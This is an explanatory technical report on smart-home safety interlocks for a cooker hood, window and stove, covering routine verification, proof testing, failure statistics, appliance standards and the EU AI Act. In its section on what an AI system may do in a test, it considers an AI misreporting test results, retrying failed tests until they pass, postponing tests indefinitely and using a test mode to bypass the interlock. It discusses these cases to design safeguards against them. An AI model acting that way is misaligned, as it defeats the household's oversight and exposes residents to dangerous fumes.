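
### Checking routines before they run

Knox's main purpose is to find out whether stored routines could ever break a rule. Suppose one routine opens the kitchen window and then switches on the hood, and a bedtime routine switches the hood off and then shuts the window. Each is safe on its own, even with the stove burning. If both run at once, the hub can mix their four commands in six ways:

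| Order of commands | Result with the stove burning |
|---|---|
| open window, hood on, hood off, shut window | allowed |
| open window, hood off, hood on, shut window | **forbidden** |
| open window, hood off, shut window, hood on | **forbidden** |
| hood off, open window, hood on, shut window | **forbidden** |
| hood off, open window, shut window, hood on | **forbidden** |
| hood off, shut window, open window, hood on | allowed |

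The routines are safe only in the two orders where one finishes before the other starts. The run-time checks described earlier would catch the dangerous orders as they happened, but Knox can warn the user when they save the second routine.

Trying every order of commands soon becomes impossible. Three routines of three commands have 1,680 orders, and seven routines of seven commands have about 7 × 10³⁶. Knox instead checks every combination of how many commands each routine has completed. For the seven routines, there are 8⁷ combinations, or about two million.

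At each point, Knox marks every comparison in a rule as true, false, unset or in conflict. A comparison is unset if no routine has changed the value, and in conflict if two routines have set it differently. In both cases, Knox uses whichever value brings the rule closer to being broken, which Menezes and colleagues call the attack state. After all four commands in the example, the hood and the window are both in conflict, so Knox treats the hood as on and the window as shut. No routine controls the stove, so Knox treats it as burning. It then reports the violation and the commands that can cause it.

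Because of this caution, Knox sometimes reports a problem that can't occur. For example, the rule "the air conditioner is on or the air conditioner is off" is always true, but when the state is unknown, Knox treats each half separately as false and reports a violation. Menezes and colleagues prove that a single routine can't cause a false alarm if each device appears only once in the rule. Ruling out false alarms for several routines together requires further conditions.

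They also prove that a perfect check is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is always fast. Their proof uses one of these problems, the question of whether any choice of yes-or-no values makes a long formula true:

1. Take any such formula, B, and let each of its values be the state of one device.
2. Add another device, D, and write the rule "D is on and B is false".
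3. Write a routine with a single command, "D on".
4. The routine is safe in every possible house only if no choice of values makes B true.

A program that always judged this routine quickly and correctly could therefore answer the question for every formula. The problem remains NP-hard even if the house always starts in a permitted combination. This doesn't make the hood rule hard to check, because the difficulty arises only when rules involve many devices.

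### How well Knox works

Menezes and colleagues simulated a home with 20 devices. With three routines of three commands each, the basic version of Knox was up to 3,102 times as fast as trying every order of the commands. With seven routines of seven commands each, trying every order took too long to measure. In that test, one set of shortcuts made Knox up to 277 times as fast as its basic version, and another made it up to 4,717 times as fast.

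The researchers also compared Knox with TapChecker, an earlier program that looks for conflicts between two routines at a time. With 500 routines, TapChecker took about 69 seconds and Knox took about a quarter of a second. Checking only pairs can miss problems. For example, suppose at most two of three sprinklers may run at once, and three routines each switch on a different one. Any two of these routines can run together safely, but all three together break the rule. Even after the researchers extended TapChecker to check groups of three, it missed up to 12.2% of the violations in one test, while Knox missed none.

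False alarms made up about 1% of Knox's reports for two routines of two commands each, and just under 4% for three routines of three commands each. Menezes and colleagues call this drop in accuracy insignificant, but the share more than tripled between two very small cases. Nobody knows the share for larger sets, because measuring it requires trying every order of the commands. A few false alarms are acceptable if they appear only when someone saves a routine, but a user who sees too many will stop reading them.

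The claim that Knox never misses a violation depends on a model of the home in which the hub and the devices never fail and only commands can change a device's state. The match-lit stove isn't a problem, since the model treats it as always burning. The window is more of a problem because, once a routine has opened it, the model treats it as open until another command closes it. The model doesn't account for a resident pushing the window shut by hand or for its motor jamming.

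Knox also can't check a command that an assistant makes up on the spot, because it works on stored routines. When an assistant suggests a new routine, the hub could use Knox to check it before saving it. The interlock still has to monitor the actual states of the hood, the stove and the window.

### Comparing defences with identical events

A complete check of the logic doesn't show whether the interlock receives the correct device states. Researchers who build run-time defences usually test this with a few cases of their own, which makes the results hard to compare. *VETIOT* (Nafis, Chowdhury and Hoque, 2023) describes a program that runs several defences with the same virtual home, rules and events.

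VetIoT runs each sequence of events twice, with and without the defence, and compares each device's final states. If they differ and the device ended in its starting state with the defence, VetIoT records that the defence blocked an unwanted action. If the final state with the defence matches neither the starting state nor the final state without the defence, VetIoT reports the result as indeterminate. In its normal mode, it checks only the states at the start and end of a run, so it would miss a dangerous combination that lasted a few seconds in between.

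IoTGuard caught every violation in its designers' tests. Nafis and colleagues later compared it with two similar systems, ExPAT and PatrIoT, on 140 random sequences of up to 15 events. IoTGuard blocked eight fewer unwanted actions than the other two.

In one failure, the home had a rule that the leak detector could shut the water valve only if there was no smoke. When the smoke detector went off, no app reacted to it. IoTGuard's server receives information only when an app is about to act, so it had no record of the smoke. The leak detector then got wet, an app sent a request to shut the valve, and the server allowed it while the sprinkler was spraying water on the fire. Testing every combination of the rule's inputs would have found nothing wrong, because the rule was correct but the server applied it to an outdated state.

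ExPAT had the opposite weakness. It checks every rule before every action, so after a simulated manual action had left the air conditioner running with the window open, it blocked an app from switching off the television. VetIoT can't distinguish such needless blocks from useful ones unless someone reviews the case. None of the three systems could prevent the manual action itself.

IoTGuard's full code wasn't publicly available, so Nafis and colleagues rewrote it from its description, and the original might do better. They reproduced only four of its six published test results, but all of those for ExPAT and PatrIoT. The sample is also small. By the rule of three, even a defence that handled all 140 sequences correctly could still fail on up to about 2% of sequences generated in the same way.

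### A language model in the role of a resident

Fuzzing tests a system with large numbers of unusual inputs, but random events rarely resemble what people do at home. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce the inputs. They simulated a room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner, a vent and a window, using real outdoor weather data from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a model read the time, temperature, humidity and device states and decided what a resident would switch on or off. Another program checked ten rules every minute.

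The simulated home broke four of the ten rules without a model and all ten with one. With a model, it most often broke the rules that keep temperature and humidity within limits and the window closed when everybody is away. Violations without a model came mainly in cold weather, while most of those with a model came in the hot months, with another peak in January. A test that covered only a few weeks could therefore miss many violations.

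This shows that commands from a simulated resident can expose problems that a home running by itself doesn't have. Li and colleagues didn't compare the language models with real people or with random commands, so the result doesn't establish that the models imitate residents well, and random switching might have broken just as many rules.

Some violations may also come from the instructions. For most devices 1 meant on and 0 meant off, but for the window 1 meant closed and 0 meant open, which could easily confuse a model. One sample answer the researchers gave the models put the temperature at 0°C and, a few lines later, at 16°C. The three models, two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2, date from 2023, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

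Fuzzing is most useful for finding situations that nobody thought of when writing the rules. For example, if a simulated resident opens the window and leaves with the heater running, the designer can decide whether the house needs another rule. But fuzzing can only find a danger if the simulation models what causes it. This simulation included neither a stove nor air pressure, so it could not have revealed the problem with the hood.

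A simulation that finds no failures proves little, however long it runs. Six years of checks once a minute would give more than three million checks, but we can't use the rule of three to set an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. The rule assumes independent trials, and the room at 8:01 is almost the same as at 8:00.

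## Testing the installed interlock again and again

An interlock can fail even if nobody changes its logic, because its parts wear out. Years after installation, a relay can weld shut or a magnet can fall off the window frame. The household may not notice, because a broken interlock looks the same as a working one until someone requests the forbidden combination. Engineers call this a hidden fault. A proof test, repeated at fixed intervals, is meant to reveal such faults.

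### What makes a test repeatable

Two people who test the same interlock should reach the same verdict, so the test instructions have to state the starting conditions, what the tester does, what to measure, how long to wait, and which result counts as a pass.

Many households already have a test like this for the garage door. An automatic door has to reverse if it hits something while closing, so that it can't crush a child. *How to Test the Safety Reversal System*, a help page from the manufacturer Chamberlain Group, describes the test. The owner opens the door fully, lays a board on the floor under its centre, and closes the door with the opener. The door must reverse when it touches the board. The company requires this test every month and after any adjustment.

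The thickness of the board matters because the opener must reverse for an obstacle but not for the floor. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) specifies an object 1½ inches (3.8 cm) high, which is the thickness of a 2x4, a common American timber, laid flat. Chamberlain's warning gives the same height, but its first step also allows a one-inch board. DASMA (2024), an association of door manufacturers, describes a test in California that uses a two-inch block, though a 2x4 is acceptable. A door that reverses when it hits a two-inch block could fail to reverse on a one-inch board. DASMA's *Paper Towels vs. 2x4s* advises owners always to use a 2x4 laid flat. A roll of paper towels is much taller, so testing with one can't show whether the door reverses close to the floor.

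The household instructions also set no time limit for the door to start reversing. In the laboratory version of the test, it has to do so within two seconds of contact. Two people testing at home might therefore disagree about whether a door that presses on the board for three seconds passes.

### A test for the hood

The hood test can use a cold stove, so that a broken interlock does no harm during the test. The test below is for the simpler rule, which lets the hood run only when the window is open. The tester puts a power meter between the interlock and the hood. Suppose the fan draws about 100 watts at full speed.

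1. Start with the stove cold, the blind up, the hood's lamp off and the window wide open. Switch on the hood at full speed. The meter must show more than 50 watts within 5 seconds.
2. Shut the window while the fan is running. The power must fall below 5 watts within 2 seconds.
3. Leave the window shut. Ask for the hood at the wall switch, then in the app, then through the AI system, waiting 60 seconds after each request. The power must stay below 5 watts throughout.
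4. Open the window and switch on the hood again. The meter must show more than 50 watts within 5 seconds.

The interlock passes only if it meets all four conditions. Without the first and last steps, a hood with a blown fuse would pass. The second step tests the trip and the third tests the permissive. The time limits suit a wired contact, but if a radio contact reports every 20 seconds and the interlock accepts readings up to a minute old, the trip needs a time limit of a little over a minute.

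The exact rule also allows the hood to run while the stove is cold, so to test the rule, the tester has to make the stove sensor report a fire. A hairdryer can warm the sensor past its threshold without producing fumes. The tester should also check that the hood runs with the window shut once the sensor has cooled.

The request through the AI system can give a misleading result, because if the assistant refuses to switch on the hood, the fan stays off without the interlock doing anything. The tester has to check the hub's log to confirm that a "hood on" command went out. If none did, the result is invalid, and the tester should send the same command directly through the hub. A direct command is also better for the monthly test, because a language model may respond differently to the same sentence next month.

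### The pressure test

The hood test shows that the fan stops when the window shuts, but not that the open window lets in enough air. German chimney sweeps check the air supply by measuring the pressure difference between the room and outdoors. *Die 4 Pascal Messung*, a handout from the instrument maker Testo, describes the procedure in 12 steps. One hose stays in the room and another leads outdoors through the window seal, and the instrument records the difference once a second for three minutes.

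The tester first brings the stove to full output, turns every extractor fan to its highest setting, and opens the doors between the stove and the fans. The tester starts measuring with a window open, then alternately shuts and opens it every 30 seconds. If the pressure in the room stays less than 4 pascals below the pressure outdoors, the stove and the fans can safely run together. For sealed stoves, which take their air from outdoors, the limit is generally 8 pascals.

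According to the trade journal energie | wasser-praxis (2010), German gas rules treat a gas appliance's air supply as sufficient if 1.6 cubic metres of air an hour flow in for every kilowatt of output, at a pressure drop of no more than 4 pascals. Planners usually calculate this from the size of the rooms, requiring 4 cubic metres of space per kilowatt and assuming that 0.4 of the air changes every hour (4 × 0.4 = 1.6). Airtight buildings fall short of this figure, so only a measurement shows whether enough air comes in. The article says specialists can also use the method for solid-fuel stoves if they allow for the differences in air supply.

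An older version of this test took five consecutive readings in the room. The tester had to discard the result if the readings differed by more than 1 pascal, which often happened even in a light wind. Newer instruments measure indoors and outdoors at the same time, through hoses of equal length that smooth out gusts. Discarding doubtful results was still right, because a pass that depends on the wind isn't repeatable.

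A window interlock complicates the pressure test because it stops the hood whenever the window shuts. The tester should open the window only as far as the contact requires for the hood to run. If the pressure drop exceeds 4 pascals at that opening, the contact needs to be moved. A chimney sweep can also measure the pressure drop with the window shut and the interlock temporarily bypassed. According to energie | wasser-praxis, if a home with a gas appliance passes this test, it needs no additional safety device.

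Some other devices use 4 pascals differently from the room test, where it is the largest permitted pressure drop. DIBt's *Allgemeine bauaufsichtliche Zulassung/Allgemeine Bauartgenehmigung Nr. Z-85.1-15* (2025) covers a monitor that compares the pressure in the room with that in the stove's flue pipe. The monitor switches off the hood if the draught stays at or below 4 pascals, the least the flue needs, for more than 150 seconds.

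The 150-second delay keeps gusts from stopping the hood unnecessarily, so a tester who waited only a minute would fail a working monitor. Measuring in the flue pipe also has an advantage over comparing indoor and outdoor pressure. In a draft approval for a monitor that compares the two, DIBt warns that such a monitor can detect escaping fumes only to a limited extent, because it doesn't measure the pressure between the room and the stove.

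### What test buttons reveal

A residual-current device protects people from electric shock. It compares the current flowing into a circuit with the current flowing back, and cuts the power if some is leaking away, for example through a person. Its test button creates a small artificial leak. Like an interlock, the device may go years without being needed, and large numbers have been tested in homes in several countries.

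In the Danish Safety Technology Authority's *Field test of installed residual current devices in Denmark* (2009), technicians applied a 30-milliamp leak to 966 devices and counted a device as faulty if it took longer than 300 milliseconds to trip. They found 69 faulty devices (7.1%), including two with a broken test circuit. The rate was 10.9% for an older type and 2.0% for a newer one. The authority thinks ageing explains most of this difference, but the technicians didn't record the devices' ages, and the newer type also has different electronics.

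The test button revealed only 25 (43%) of the 58 faulty devices in the authority's final count. The other 33 tripped when the technician pressed it, so a householder would have thought they worked. The button creates a leak of 70 to 75 milliamps, so a device that no longer trips at 30 milliamps may still trip when someone presses the button. A proof test should therefore use a condition as hard to detect as the real danger. For the hood, the tester should also try the window slightly ajar, because a contact that correctly reports a shut window may still report a narrow gap as open.

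The count of 58 excludes six other devices that were too slow at first but worked normally after tripping once or twice, probably because a stuck mechanism had come loose. The technicians were told not to press the button or trip the device by hand before the measurement; otherwise, they might have missed these six. The first attempt should also count when testing an interlock, so if the hood keeps running on the first try and stops on the second, the interlock has failed.

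British results were better. A firm tested 607 devices in social housing for the Electrical Safety Council's *RCDs put to the test* (2007) and found that more than 96% worked. The council said the test button would have revealed most, if not all, of the failures, which is hard to reconcile with the Danish result. One likely reason for the difference is that the British failures included welded contacts, misaligned parts and debris, which can stop a device completely, while the Danish test also counted devices that had only become slow or insensitive.

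Most of the British householders admitted they had never pressed the button. In six cases, somebody had bypassed the device to stop it tripping unnecessarily. At most 24 devices had failed, so these six were at least a quarter of the failures. Step 2 of the hood test would reveal an interlock bypassed in the same way.

In the United States, home inspectors tested similar devices for a manufacturers' association, and Greene (2004) reanalysed the results for the Consumer Product Safety Commission in *Analysis of GFCI Data*. Of the devices tested, 8.3% of the 2,527 built into sockets and 14.4% of the 153 in breaker panels did not work. The failure rate for sockets was 20.3% outdoors and 3.8% in kitchens. A laboratory examined 90 of the failed sockets and found that 56% worked when wired correctly. Electricians had noticed wiring mistakes in 13 of the 90 and may have missed others. Many of these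 devices would have passed a test on a workbench, so the household has to test an interlock where it is installed.

None of these studies compared homes that test their devices regularly with homes that don't, so they don't show how much regular testing helps. The six Danish devices that recovered suggest that tripping a device now and then can keep it working. Apart from this effect, testing helps only if it reveals a fault that someone then repairs.

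### How the test interval affects the risk

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how likely a device with hidden faults is to fail when someone needs it. The result is the probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

PFD = λT/2

Here λ (lambda) is the rate at which hidden dangerous faults occur, and T is the time between tests. Suppose λ is 2 faults per million hours and the interlock is tested yearly, so T is 8,760 hours. The probability of a fault between two tests is then λT = 0.0175. A fault is equally likely to occur at any time in the interval, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. The interlock is therefore broken for 0.0175 ÷ 2 = 0.0088 of the time, which is its PFD. With monthly tests, T is 730 hours and the PFD is 0.0007.

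λ is an assumed value, but it seems about right given the American data. With λ at 2 per million hours and no testing, about 2% of devices would be broken after one year and 18% after eleven. Greene found that 2.9% of the sockets did not work in homes less than two years old, and 8.9% in homes between ten and twelve years old. He had to use the age of the house in place of the age of the socket, so some sockets were newer than the houses they were in. An interlock has different parts, so its failure rate could be higher or lower.

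The formula is valid only if the test finds every dangerous fault. If a test finds 43% of them, as the Danish buttons did, the other 57% accumulate for as long as the device is in use. With the same λ, the probability that such a fault has disabled the interlock after ten years is almost 10%, however often someone presses the button.

### When demands come more often than tests

The formula also assumes that demands are rare. Suppose that once in five years someone asks to turn on the hood while the stove is burning and the window is shut. With yearly tests, the expected accident rate is 0.2 × 0.0088, or about 0.0018 a year, which is one accident in roughly 570 years.

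If an AI system makes 50 such requests a year, the same calculation gives 50 × 0.0088 = 0.44 accidents a year. That is 25 accidents for every fault, because the interlock develops only 0.0175 faults a year. But if the first accident reveals the fault and somebody repairs it, each fault can cause only one accident. With about one request a week, a request almost always follows a fault before the yearly test, so the accident rate approaches the fault rate λ, about 0.0175 a year, or one in 57 years.

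A more exact formula covers both cases. If demands come at random times and x is the average number between two tests, the share of faults that lead to an accident before the next test is

1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x

This share is about x/2 when x is small, which gives the same result as the simple formula, and it approaches 1 when x is large. The expected number of accidents a year in the table is this share multiplied by 0.0175.

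| Time between tests | One demand in five years | Two demands a year | 50 demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.0016 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| A month | 0.00015 | 0.0014 | 0.013 |
| A day | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.0011 |

Changing from yearly to monthly tests makes accidents about eleven times rarer if there is one demand every five years, but prevents less than a quarter of them if there are 50 demands a year. A household that relies on monthly tests therefore also has to keep demands rare.

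This assumes that somebody notices the first time the interlock fails. With the hood, people may smell a little smoke and simply open a window. The fault then remains until the next test, and 0.44 a year is after all the expected number of times the hood runs when it shouldn't. A separate alarm that sounds whenever the fan draws current with the window shut would reveal the fault the first time. The alarm needs its own window contact, or the fault that disabled the interlock could also silence the alarm.

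### Logging and limiting demands

Each dangerous request that an interlock blocks is a demand that could have gone through if the interlock had had a hidden fault. The household should therefore count these demands in the interlock's log, leaving out those made during tests. If there are 50 in a year, someone should find the cause, which may be a routine that starts the hood at dinner time or an assistant that has no information about the stove.

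The AI system can reduce demands by reading the interlock's status before it asks for the hood, or by running its own copy of the rule. If this stops 48 of the 50 requests, the interlock has to block only two a year. With monthly tests, the accident rate falls from 0.013 to 0.0014. The interlock can also alert the household after, say, three demands in a month, but it should keep blocking requests however high the count gets.

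A model update can suddenly change the number of demands on the interlock without changing the interlock. The household should therefore compare the log before and after an update. If demands rise from one a year to one a week, the old test interval is too long, even if the interlock passes every test.

### Automatic self-tests

Nobody will test a hood by hand every day, but a controller can test some of its own parts before each start. Suppose two relays in series supply the hood. The controller closes only the first and checks for voltage at the hood, which would mean the second has welded shut. It then opens the first, closes the second, and checks again. This takes less than a second and reveals a weld in either relay while the other can still stop the hood. If either check detects voltage, the controller leaves both relays switched off and reports the fault.

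Home safety devices already use self-tests. The flue monitor that DIBt approved compares readings from two pressure sensors and switches the hood off if one drifts, for example because of a kinked hose. The revised US standard for protective sockets requires them to test themselves periodically, according to czars in the electricians' forum post *revised ul 943 gfci receptacles*.

Once a self-test runs fairly often, the share of faults it can detect matters more than its frequency. Suppose an hourly self-test detects 90% of dangerous faults and a thorough yearly test detects the rest. With 50 demands a year, the self-test cuts the accident rate from 0.017 to about 0.0018. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the 10% of faults that the self-test misses, so running it every minute would hardly help.

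A relay test can't reveal that the magnet has fallen off the window or that a blind is blocking the air. Two pressure sensors that share a blocked opening in the flue pipe could both give the same wrong reading. DIBt therefore still requires the owner of the flue monitor to run a function test at least once a month.

### Creating faults on purpose

An interlock may have circuits that detect broken cables or frozen programs, and these circuits can have hidden faults too. The ordinary hood test doesn't use them, because nothing is wrong with the cable or the program. Fault injection tests them by deliberately creating a fault and checking how the interlock reacts.

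DIBt requires such tests in the factory that makes the flue monitor. Workers apply pressure to one sensor but not the other, short-circuit and then disconnect the temperature sensor, and simulate a kinked or blocked hose. The monitor must switch off its output each time. An installer can do something similar in the finished home:

| Deliberate fault | State of the home | Required result |
|---|---|---|
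| Unplug the window contact's cable | window open, hood running | hood stops |
| Connect the contact's two wires together | window shut, someone requests the hood | hood stays off |
| Send a false "window open" message through the hub | window shut, someone requests the hood | hood stays off |
| Switch off the hub, then shut the window | hood running | hood stops |
| Freeze the controller's program | window open, hood running | hood stops within a few seconds |
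| Cut the controller's power | window open, hood running | hood stops |

The stove should be cold for all of these tests, and an electrician should do any that involve mains wiring. The second test fails with the simplest wired interlock because it has no resistor at the end of the cable to reveal a short circuit.

Each injected fault also creates a danger, because someone may forget to remove it. A piece of wire left across the contact would disable the interlock, as the bypasses did in the six British homes. The installer should therefore repeat the ordinary hood test after removing the last fault, and record that result as the final one.

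### When to test again before the next date

A pressure measurement describes the home on the day of the test. Testo says that any change to the stove, the fans or the building requires a new measurement. energie | wasser-praxis lists new windows, outside insulation, altered interior doors and a more powerful extractor as changes that invalidate the result. These changes don't affect the interlock's wiring, so the interlock could still pass the hood test even if the open window no longer lets in enough air.

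For a new tumble dryer, the tester repeats the hood test with the dryer, then measures the pressure with the dryer and the hood running together. A new assistant or app gives people another way to request the hood, so the tester adds it to step 3. After an update to the interlock's program, the tester repeats the complete logic check, the hood test and the fault injection, because the update could have broken the handling of a missing reading.

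Repairs are another reason to test. DASMA advises technicians to test the garage door's reversal after working on the door, the opener or the remote controls. Even replacing the battery in the window contact is reason to test the hood interlock, since the contact may have shifted on the frame. The household should also test the interlock after any unexplained trip.

If a demand occurs once every five years on average, even a home with no interlock has about a one-in-three chance of going five years without a demand. Owners may still see little point in testing if nothing has gone wrong so far. energie | wasser-praxis reports that kitchen fitters or the owners themselves had added most of the hoods that chimney sweeps found in homes with open-flued fires, without considering safety. The sweeps had trouble persuading these owners to install an interlock, because the owners had used the hood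 and the fire for years without an accident.

### What the AI system may do in a test

An AI system can do much of the testing. It can choose a time when someone is at home and the stove is cold, remind the resident, close a motorised window, send the requests for the hood, and order a new battery. It can also start a test early if the log shows an unusual number of demands on the interlock.

A person reading the power meter should decide whether the interlock has passed, or a fixed program in the interlock should do so by comparing the fan's measured power with the 5-watt limit. The AI system must not decide, because it may rely on the hub, which can show the hood as off while the fan is running. It may also confuse the cooker hood with the bathroom fan, both when it sends the request and when it reads the result, and then report that everything worked.

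To complete its task, an AI system might also repeat a failed test until it passes. If a relay sticks in three out of ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass in three tests is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The interlock should therefore store every result, and one failure should keep the hood off until someone has found the cause.

The AI system could also postpone the tests indefinitely. To prevent this, the interlock can record the date of the last pass, warn the household after 45 days without a new one, and keep the hood off after 60. The interlock should have no test mode that lets the hood run with the window shut, because an AI system that can start a test could use that mode to bypass the interlock.

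## What product standards and law require

The manufacturer, not the household, decides what an appliance does when a relay sticks or a command arrives from an app. Laws, standards and certificates all influence that decision, but only laws are binding.

The EU's Low Voltage Directive requires electrical appliances to be safe but leaves the details to standards. If a manufacturer follows a standard recognised by the European Commission, the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that uses another method has to show that the product meets the law. Under this directive, manufacturers can test their products and declare them safe themselves, without a certificate from a testing firm confirming that the product meets a standard.

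The main standard for household appliances is IEC 60335-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to the foreword of the latest edition, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), IEC publications are recommendations, and IEC does not certify anything itself. Other parts of the series add requirements for particular appliances. The series covers about 136 kinds of appliance, according to CENELEC, the body that adapts it for Europe.

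IEC 60335-1 excludes information technology and audio equipment, so a hub or a smart speaker falls under a different standard. A laboratory can therefore approve a range hood and a smart speaker without connecting them to each other.

### Software classes

In a protective electronic circuit, software may be all that prevents an accident when another part fails. An interpretation sheet of February 2007, included in IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), sorts software by what its failure would do:

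- Class A software runs ordinary functions, such as a clock display.
- Class B software causes a hazard by failing only if the appliance also has another fault.
- Class C software causes a hazard by failing on its own.

Software in a protective circuit has to be class B or C. For example, a water heater with a thermostat might use a program, instead of a separate thermal cut-out, to switch off the element at 80°C. The water boils only if the thermostat sticks and the program fails, so the program is class B. If one program both controls the temperature and acts as the cut-out, it is class C because its failure alone can boil the water.

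Two tables in the current edition list the faults that protective software must handle, such as a memory cell stuck at one value. The tables correspond roughly to classes B and C. Evaluators also examine how the designer specified, structured and validated the program. A language model seems unlikely to pass, because nobody designed the individual steps by which it reaches a decision.

The classes don't fit the hood well. If the hood's controller lets the fan run while the stove burns and the window is shut, the fumes come from the stove, so a laboratory that tests the hood alone may have no reason to count this as a hazard of the hood.

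IEC requires a new evaluation and repeated tests after any software change that could affect the results for a protective circuit. A new clock display, for example, needs no new tests if it can't disturb the protective program. The 2007 sheet does not mention software that changes its own behaviour by learning. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by keeping the learned component out of the protective circuit.

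### Fault tests

IEC's *Amendment 2* (2006) added several tests for faults that also matter to interlocks. In one, the tester bridges a relay's contacts while the appliance runs, which imitates the contacts welding shut. If the relay has several contacts, the tester bridges them all at once, so two contacts in the same relay don't count as two protections.

Another test checks how an appliance recovers from a drop in supply voltage. The tester finds the voltage at which the appliance stops responding, then runs it again and lowers the voltage to about 10% below that point for a minute. When the voltage recovers, the appliance must continue where it stopped or wait for someone to restart it by hand. The test isn't required for an appliance that can restart at any point in its cycle without causing harm.

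The tester also exposes appliances to electrical interference while they are off or in standby. The appliances must either stay off or start without a dangerous malfunction. IEC gives the example of a heating appliance with flammable material left on it. The test would not necessarily catch a microwave that starts because of a worn, sticky button, since that isn't electrical interference.

### Starting an appliance from another room

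The same amendment defined remote operation as control by a command that someone can give out of sight of the appliance, for example by telecommunications or sound. An infrared remote control doesn't count by itself, but a voice assistant does.

An appliance that could be dangerous when running unattended needs a stop switch that is easy to see and reach. An oven also needs a set cooking time before it can start remotely, but a washing machine doesn't because it stops at the end of its cycle. The appliance's own controls take priority over remote commands, so someone standing at the oven can switch it off whatever commands an app sends.

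The IEC lists fans and window motors among its examples of appliances that can operate remotely without a hazard, which is reasonable for each one alone. But an AI system that starts an extractor fan and shuts a motorised window while the wood stove burns creates the forbidden combination with two compliant appliances. Giving priority to the local controls doesn't prevent this, since a resident can press the fan's button without thinking of the stove.

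### Annex U and public networks

The sixth edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), introduced Annex U for appliances that communicate through public networks. UL's *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a summary by a company that sells testing and certification, sets out the main requirements:

- Software for network communication must be separate from the rest.
- Safe operation must not depend on the remote connection.
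- The appliance's own controls must take priority over remote communication.
- The appliance must identify the user or device, verify that identity, and check what it is allowed to do.
- The software must use cryptography and detect corrupted or incomplete messages.

Annex U applies when an appliance downloads safety-related software, or other software that the manufacturer hasn't separated from the safety-related parts. It also applies when the appliance receives data that could affect its safety, such as new settings for a washing machine's cycle. It doesn't apply if the appliance only sends status messages, or if its compliance with the standard doesn't depend on software. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to use a mechanical cut-out, which protects the user and can make the cybersecurity evaluation unnecessary.

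These access checks block commands from strangers, but not mistaken commands from an assistant with valid credentials. The requirement that safety must not depend on the connection is more useful here. It rules out a water heater that relies on a signal from a cloud service to stop heating.

The sixth edition can be used only with product-specific parts written for it, and UL notes that manufacturers may still have to use older versions while countries adopt the new one. A newly bought appliance may therefore not have been evaluated under Annex U.

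### The October 2025 amendment

IEC's latest changes, in *Amendment 1* (2025), clarify how much separation software needs. Functions count as separate if they can interact only through defined data interfaces. Two processors on independent hardware qualify, and so does one processor with properly separated routines, dedicated memory, and checks on timing and errors. Functions that share one chip are not fully independent, however, because damage to the chip would stop both.

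The amendment also defines safety-related software and communication software. The consolidated edition adds a figure with examples of separation and a table of partitioning principles. The title of the table of security measures in Annex U changed from "Examples of acceptable measures" to "Acceptable measures", which suggests that manufacturers have less freedom to choose other measures.

Another new rule works much like an interlock. If an appliance has a door, shutter or filter that protects the user from harmful light, the light must stay within safe limits even when someone opens or removes that part. If an electronic circuit provides this protection, the tester introduces faults one at a time and repeats the check. If the circuit is programmable, its software must also handle the general faults in Annex R, the standard's annex on software.

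The IEC committee recommends that countries adopt the changes 12 to 36 months after publication, between the end of October 2026 and October 2028.

None of the new definitions concerns AI. In CENELEC's *Business Plan* (2021), the European committee for household appliances expected revised EU directives to require new work on AI and remote operation, but the forecast contained no draft rule. CENELEC's 2026 account of the committee's work describes no proposal on AI either. It describes a further European amendment to the general standard, then at its final vote, and 121 product-specific standards due within a year. The amendment responds to restrictions that the Commission had raised about the previous edition.

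The committee calls its work "generally a reactive process", in which it amends standards after safety problems occur in the field. This is understandable for toasters, whose faults change slowly, but it means that AI products may be in homes for years before a specific rule covers them.

### Two recalls of smart heaters

In November 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 512,500 wirelessly controlled portable heaters. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) lists 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn. Testing found that the heaters did not meet UL 1278, a voluntary safety standard, and that their wireless control features posed a risk of overheating and fire. The notice doesn't specify which safeguard was missing or how many of the incidents involved a remote command.

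The heaters had been on sale for three years. Owners could get a refund by cutting the power cord and sending in a photograph. The standard was voluntary, but failing to meet it contributed to the recall, and federal law prohibits anyone from selling products under such a recall.

Four months earlier, Atomi had recalled about 99,400 smart heaters that could turn on without user input. CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024) lists one report of this and no injuries. The recall was still justified, because a heater that turns on by itself could ignite a nearby curtain with no one in the room.

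### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The Act's strictest duties for AI in products apply to "high-risk" systems. A learned component in a home product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in the Act, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The same rule applies to an AI system that is itself such a product.

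The EU's law on gas appliances is on the list and requires outside assessment. The Low Voltage Directive is not on it. The law on radio equipment, which covers appliances with Wi-Fi, is listed but usually lets manufacturers assess their own products. The results can be surprising:

| Learned component | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flame monitor in a gas boiler | yes | it performs a safety function, and the boiler needs outside assessment |
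| Program that chooses a gas boiler's water temperature, with separate cut-outs | probably not | the cut-outs still prevent danger if it fails |
| Only frost protection in a gas boiler | probably | its failure could burst pipes, and danger to property counts |
| Temperature limiter in an electric water heater | usually not | the Low Voltage Directive is not on the list |
| Voice assistant that can switch on the hood | usually not | it is not a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment |

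These answers are based on the 2024 text. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or, for AI built into products, 2 August 2028. The amendment also made other changes, so a manufacturer should check the current definition and list before relying on the table.

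Under the EU AI Act, the manufacturer of a high-risk product must manage its risks throughout its life, document the design, and ensure that the system records events, allows human oversight, and is robust against errors. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make the system robust but doesn't require a separate interlock. An interlock that only follows fixed rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act.

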